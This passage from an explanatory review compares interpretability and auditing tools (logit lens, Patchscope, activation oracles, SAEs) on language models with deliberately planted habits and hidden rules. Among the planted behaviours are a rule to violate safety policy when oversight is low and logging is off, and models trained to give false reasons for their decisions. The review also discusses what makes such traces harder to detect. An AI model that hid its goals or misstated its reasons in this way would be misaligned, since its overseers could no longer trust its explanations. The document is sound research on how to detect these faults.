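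$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_j(x_i) - h^{\text{original}}_j(x_i)\right),$$

where $h_j(x_i)$ is the middle-layer activation at token $j$ of text $x_i$.

One way to read such a difference is the logit lens, which borrows the model's own last step. A language model turns its final activation into a score for every possible next token by normalizing it and multiplying it by a matrix $W_U$. The logit lens does the same with an activation from an earlier layer, or with a difference between two activations:

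$$\text{scores} = W_U \, \text{norm}(\bar{\delta}_j).$$

The tokens with the highest scores serve as a rough description. A related method, Patchscope, inserts the difference into a prompt that gets the model to repeat words, and records which word the model outputs. The researchers also steered the model by adding the difference to its activations while it generated text.

One of the 33 models had acquired a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. Patchscope produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" from the model's activations on unrelated text. When the researchers steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response mentioned a "cozy cat coffee".

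An auditing agent that saw these readings and could send the model five prompts identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the models. The best agent without the readings did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. Every training text has the same subject, so the model predicts those texts better if it leans toward the subject all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the tuned model's activation that lies along $\bar{\delta}$ with the original model's:

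$$\tilde{h} = P h^{\text{original}} + (I - P)\, h^{\text{tuned}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar{\delta}\bar{\delta}^\top}{\|\bar{\delta}\|^2}.$$

All three models they tested then got worse at predicting the training texts, and two of them got better at ordinary text.

Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. A tool that works by detecting the trace of narrow training may therefore miss a fault that came from broad training.

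Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the trace. The researchers used 40,000 documents asserting false facts, and adding only 4,000 web texts made a clear difference. With equal amounts of both, none of the agents averaged more than 2 out of 5, the grade for naming only the subject. But one of the three models also learned the false facts less well, so part of the drop may have occurred because there was less to find.

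### The same habit planted in seven ways

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, avoided that problem by keeping the strength of the planted habit constant. They chose three harmless habits: giving false baking advice (such as baking cakes at 450°F), favoring Italian dishes whenever food comes up, and mentioning submarines in military contexts.

The researchers planted each habit with demonstrations, documents, or direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Using each of these with and without an equal amount of unrelated data gave six methods. The seventh, *integrated DPO*, is closest to how a habit might arise by accident. They repeated the DPO stage of OLMo, an open model whose training data is public, with the habit written into less than 2.5% of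 the roughly 380,000 pairs.

The researchers adjusted the amount and speed of training until the versions of a habit appeared about equally often, nearly always within six percentage points of the integrated version. For OLMo, the submarine habit appeared in 75% to 81% of replies to military prompts, and the Italian habit appeared in 9% to 15% of replies about food. There were 61 models, including those built on Google's Gemma, and all had about a billion parameters.

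The tools' success still varied widely. The logit lens, applied to the difference between each model and the original, gave submarine-related words 69% of the probability for a model trained on demonstrations and 3% for the integrated one, even though the two models mentioned submarines at similar rates (75% and 81%, respectively).

The researchers also trained 96 "students" to imitate the replies of models that had a habit. Each student started from a different original model than its teacher, because a student built on the same one can pick up a teacher's traits from text that seems unrelated to them. This table shows how often an investigator using activation oracles identified the habit:

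| Models | Habit identified |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
| Students of models trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Students of models trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of models trained with DPO | 5.6% |

Students of directly trained models averaged 16.3%, less than half the rate of those models. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained models show the effects of oddly written training data, whereas a student learns from replies in its teacher's normal style.

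Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably make habits harder to find. Across eight comparisons with activation oracles, it lowered the success rate in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. This conflicts with the earlier result from Minder and colleagues, but they kept the number of planted documents fixed, whereas Szablewski and colleagues kept the habit's strength fixed, which sometimes took more planted data. One version of the baking habit needed about 6,750 baking examples with mixing and 2,688 without. The extra examples may have restored some of the trace.

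The ranking of the methods changed from one habit to another and between OLMo and Gemma, so no correction factor can make up for the choice of method. Most of the strong results also required the original model for comparison, which an auditor may not have. SAEs did so poorly on unrelated prompts that the researchers left them out of the main results. Only one of the 12 models they tested with SAEs gave a signal above the noise. The models are tiny by current standards, and nobody has repeated the experiment on a large one. However, AuditBench used a 70-billion-parameter model, and the value of white-box tools there also depended on how the researchers had planted the behavior.

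### What the model would have said anyway

A tool can also look good on a planted fault because the comparison group never asked the model the obvious question. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built 720 small models to control for this. Each model makes a yes/no decision from ten labeled fields, using a hidden rule that depends on one to four of them. In one scenario, the decision is whether to violate a safety policy, and the rule might be to do so if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

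A third of the models learned to give their true rule as the reason for a decision. Another third learned to give a false rule based on other fields, and the rest were not trained to give reasons. An auditing agent saw ten random cases with the model's answers, inferred a rule from them, and used it to predict the answers to 90 more cases. Some agents also received one tool's output for the ten cases.

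Let $D$ be the ten cases, $V$ the model's stated reason, $X$ a new case, $Y$ the model's answer to it and $W$ the tool's output. Zhong and colleagues prove that $W$ can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)},$$

where $I$ is the information about $Y$ that $W$ adds to the other three. If the model has already stated its true rule, no tool has much left to add.

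These are the agents' accuracies, in percent:

| Added to the ten cases | Model gives no reason | True reason | False reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP, a refined form of it | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
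| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Agents given a tool's output did not also see the model's stated reason. The stated reason was more useful than any of the tools when it was true. When it was false, the two gradient methods helped by about 3 to 5 points, and the other tools made no reliable difference.

For some of the fields, the researchers measured what determined each tool's scores. Whether the rule used a field accounted for 56% of the variation in RelP's scores but only 2% of the variation in the logit lens scores. The logit lens scores depended mainly on which field was being scored (47%), whether or not the model used it. The tools in the CHIVE experiments also rarely revealed causes.

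Pando's rules are simple and its fields have labels, so Zhong and colleagues consider it an easy test. They argue that a tool is unlikely to work in a real audit if it fails this test. Their argument depends on the planted models being otherwise normal.

### Is the model still normal?

In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang and colleagues argue that researchers should check this before they use a planted model to judge a tool. They propose three criteria:

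- *The behavior is in place.* The model shows it often when the trigger is present and seldom when it is absent.
- *Abilities are preserved.* The model scores about as well as the original on tests of knowledge and in ordinary conversation.
- *Outputs are natural.* Another language model can't tell its reasoning from the original's, and the trace that Minder and colleagues found is not readable in its activations.

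All eleven earlier papers in the review reported how often the behavior appeared, but none fully reported how well the model could still hold a conversation.

To repair a damaged model, they average its weights with the original's:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{tuned}} = W_{\text{original}} + q\,(W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{original}}).$$

The merged model keeps a fraction $q$ of the change that training made. One of the clinical models was biased toward recommending aggressive treatment for young patients. This bias was as frequent at $q = 0.8$ as before merging, and became too rare only at $q = 0.6$ and below. As $q$ fell, medical accuracy and the naturalness of the reasoning moved back toward the original model's.

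They also recommend DPO over training on demonstrations, and advise against mixing in chat data without a specific reason. Minder and colleagues instead advise mixing in as much unrelated data as possible. In all six comparisons, chat data made the clinical models' reasoning less natural. After training that included one chat collection, they wrote bullet lists in 11.1% of their reasoning, compared with 1.5% for the original model. The clinical models already had almost no readable trace without chat data, so they didn't need mixing to reduce it.

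An examination of 80 of Pando's models found considerable damage. On a scale where 1 means no different from the original, the models averaged 0.86 for conversation and 0.47 for natural reasoning. One model, which had learned only to answer "yes" or "no", wrote nothing when asked for its reason. The training had damaged its ability to explain, but an auditor might mistake its silence for concealment.

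Wang and colleagues retrained the 80 models on the same rules with DPO, which undid much of the damage. The logit lens improved most on the models whose abilities recovered most ($p = 0.0002$). For one car-buying model, "BMW" rose from an average rank of 23 to 8 in the readings for cases where the brand usually decided the answer. Accuracy with the logit lens rose from 56% to 76%. Damaged models may therefore explain some of the tool's failure in Pando, which weakens the argument from an easy test. But the correlation doesn't establish that the logit lens would now beat the agent with no tool. Among the other tools, only circuit tracing showed a similar but less robust correlation.

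A related result shows that such correlations can mislead. Among the models as originally released, agents recovered rules more easily from the more capable ones with nearly every tool. So did the agent that saw only ten correct answers, which the model's general ability could not have affected. The rules themselves caused the pattern. Some rules with three fields depend on only one, because either answer to the other questions leads to the same decision. A simple rule is easier to guess and also does less damage to the model when researchers train it in. Once Wang and colleagues controlled for this, the correlations disappeared. They consider the comparison before and after retraining safe because each rule stayed the same, although scores could not improve on rules that agents had already recovered perfectly.

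### Do realistic models hide their habits better?

Wang and colleagues also reran two tools on 19 of the OLMo models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, and the two studies appear to conflict. Szablewski and colleagues had found that more realistic training often made habits harder to read, whereas Wang and colleagues found that the logit lens revealed habits better in models that had stayed closer to the original.

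Szablewski and colleagues use "realistic" to describe how the model got its habit, while Wang and colleagues use it to describe how well the finished model still talks and reasons. Training that is more realistic in the first sense can produce a model that is less realistic in the second. Mixing unrelated data into demonstrations imitates real training, but the baking model trained that way scored 3.85 out of 10 for conversation, compared with 5.14 for the one trained on demonstrations alone.

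But this doesn't resolve the conflict, because the integrated DPO models are realistic in both senses. They were among the hardest models for activation oracles, and yet the integrated submarine model had the highest logit lens score of its group in the reanalysis. The choice of tool explains more. These are the rank correlations between a model's abilities and how well each tool revealed its habit:

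| Tool and what it read | Knowledge | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle, difference from original | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Activation oracle, model alone | −0.31 | −0.20 |
| Logit lens, difference from original | +0.16 | +0.01 |
| Logit lens, model alone | +0.76 | +0.61 |

Only the last row differs significantly from zero. For activation oracles, staying close to the original did not make habits easier to read, so the reanalysis does not contradict the earlier finding.

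The last row is also weak evidence. Models trained with DPO kept more of their abilities and had higher logit lens scores, so the training method could have caused both. The signal is very faint too, since even in the best submarine model, words related to the habit received less than 0.1% of the probability.

Szablewski and colleagues estimated how high such scores can get by chance. To do this, they had the judge for one habit score models with a different habit. Submarine models examined alone scored highest in the middle layer, but their scores there were no higher than this estimate. The words that counted as signs of the submarine habit included "ships", "Mines" and "defenders", which a model without the habit might also produce. Running the same test on the original OLMo would help show whether the scores have anything to do with the habit.

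The clinical models also show no consistent pattern. They were examined with the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that corrects for what later layers do. The lens revealed more of the race bias in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy (correlation +0.49), but less of the sex bias in models that had kept more of their conversational ability (−0.40). An experimenter therefore can't assume that using a model that has kept more of its abilities makes the test either harder or easier.

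### A checklist for planted-fault results

1. *Several training methods.* The same fault should be in models trained in different ways, including one in which it is spread through ordinary training data or learned from another model's replies. Success should be reported for each method separately.
2. *Matched behavior rates.* The experimenter should measure how often the fault appears, both on prompts that should trigger it and on others. With 435 prompts and a rate near 30%, as for the baking habit, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points. Two models can then differ by about 6 points through chance alone.
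3. *Intact abilities.* The planted model should do about as well as the original on knowledge tests and in conversation. The original should also go through the audit, to show whether the tool reports the fault in a model that doesn't have it.
4. *A black-box baseline.* Auditors without the tool need the same cases and the same number of prompts, and they should be free to ask the model for its reasons.
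5. *A natural case where one exists.* The CHIVE experiments used behaviors that nobody had planted, and tools that had found planted habits gave no uplift. The task was different, though, since the predictors had to judge the effects of edits instead of finding a hidden fault. A closer comparison would use faults that developers have already traced to a cause, such as the mistranslated training examples that made Claude Opus 4.6 answer English questions in Russian. If developers kept the faulty versions, they could give them to auditors who don't know the cause, half of them with the tool and half without.
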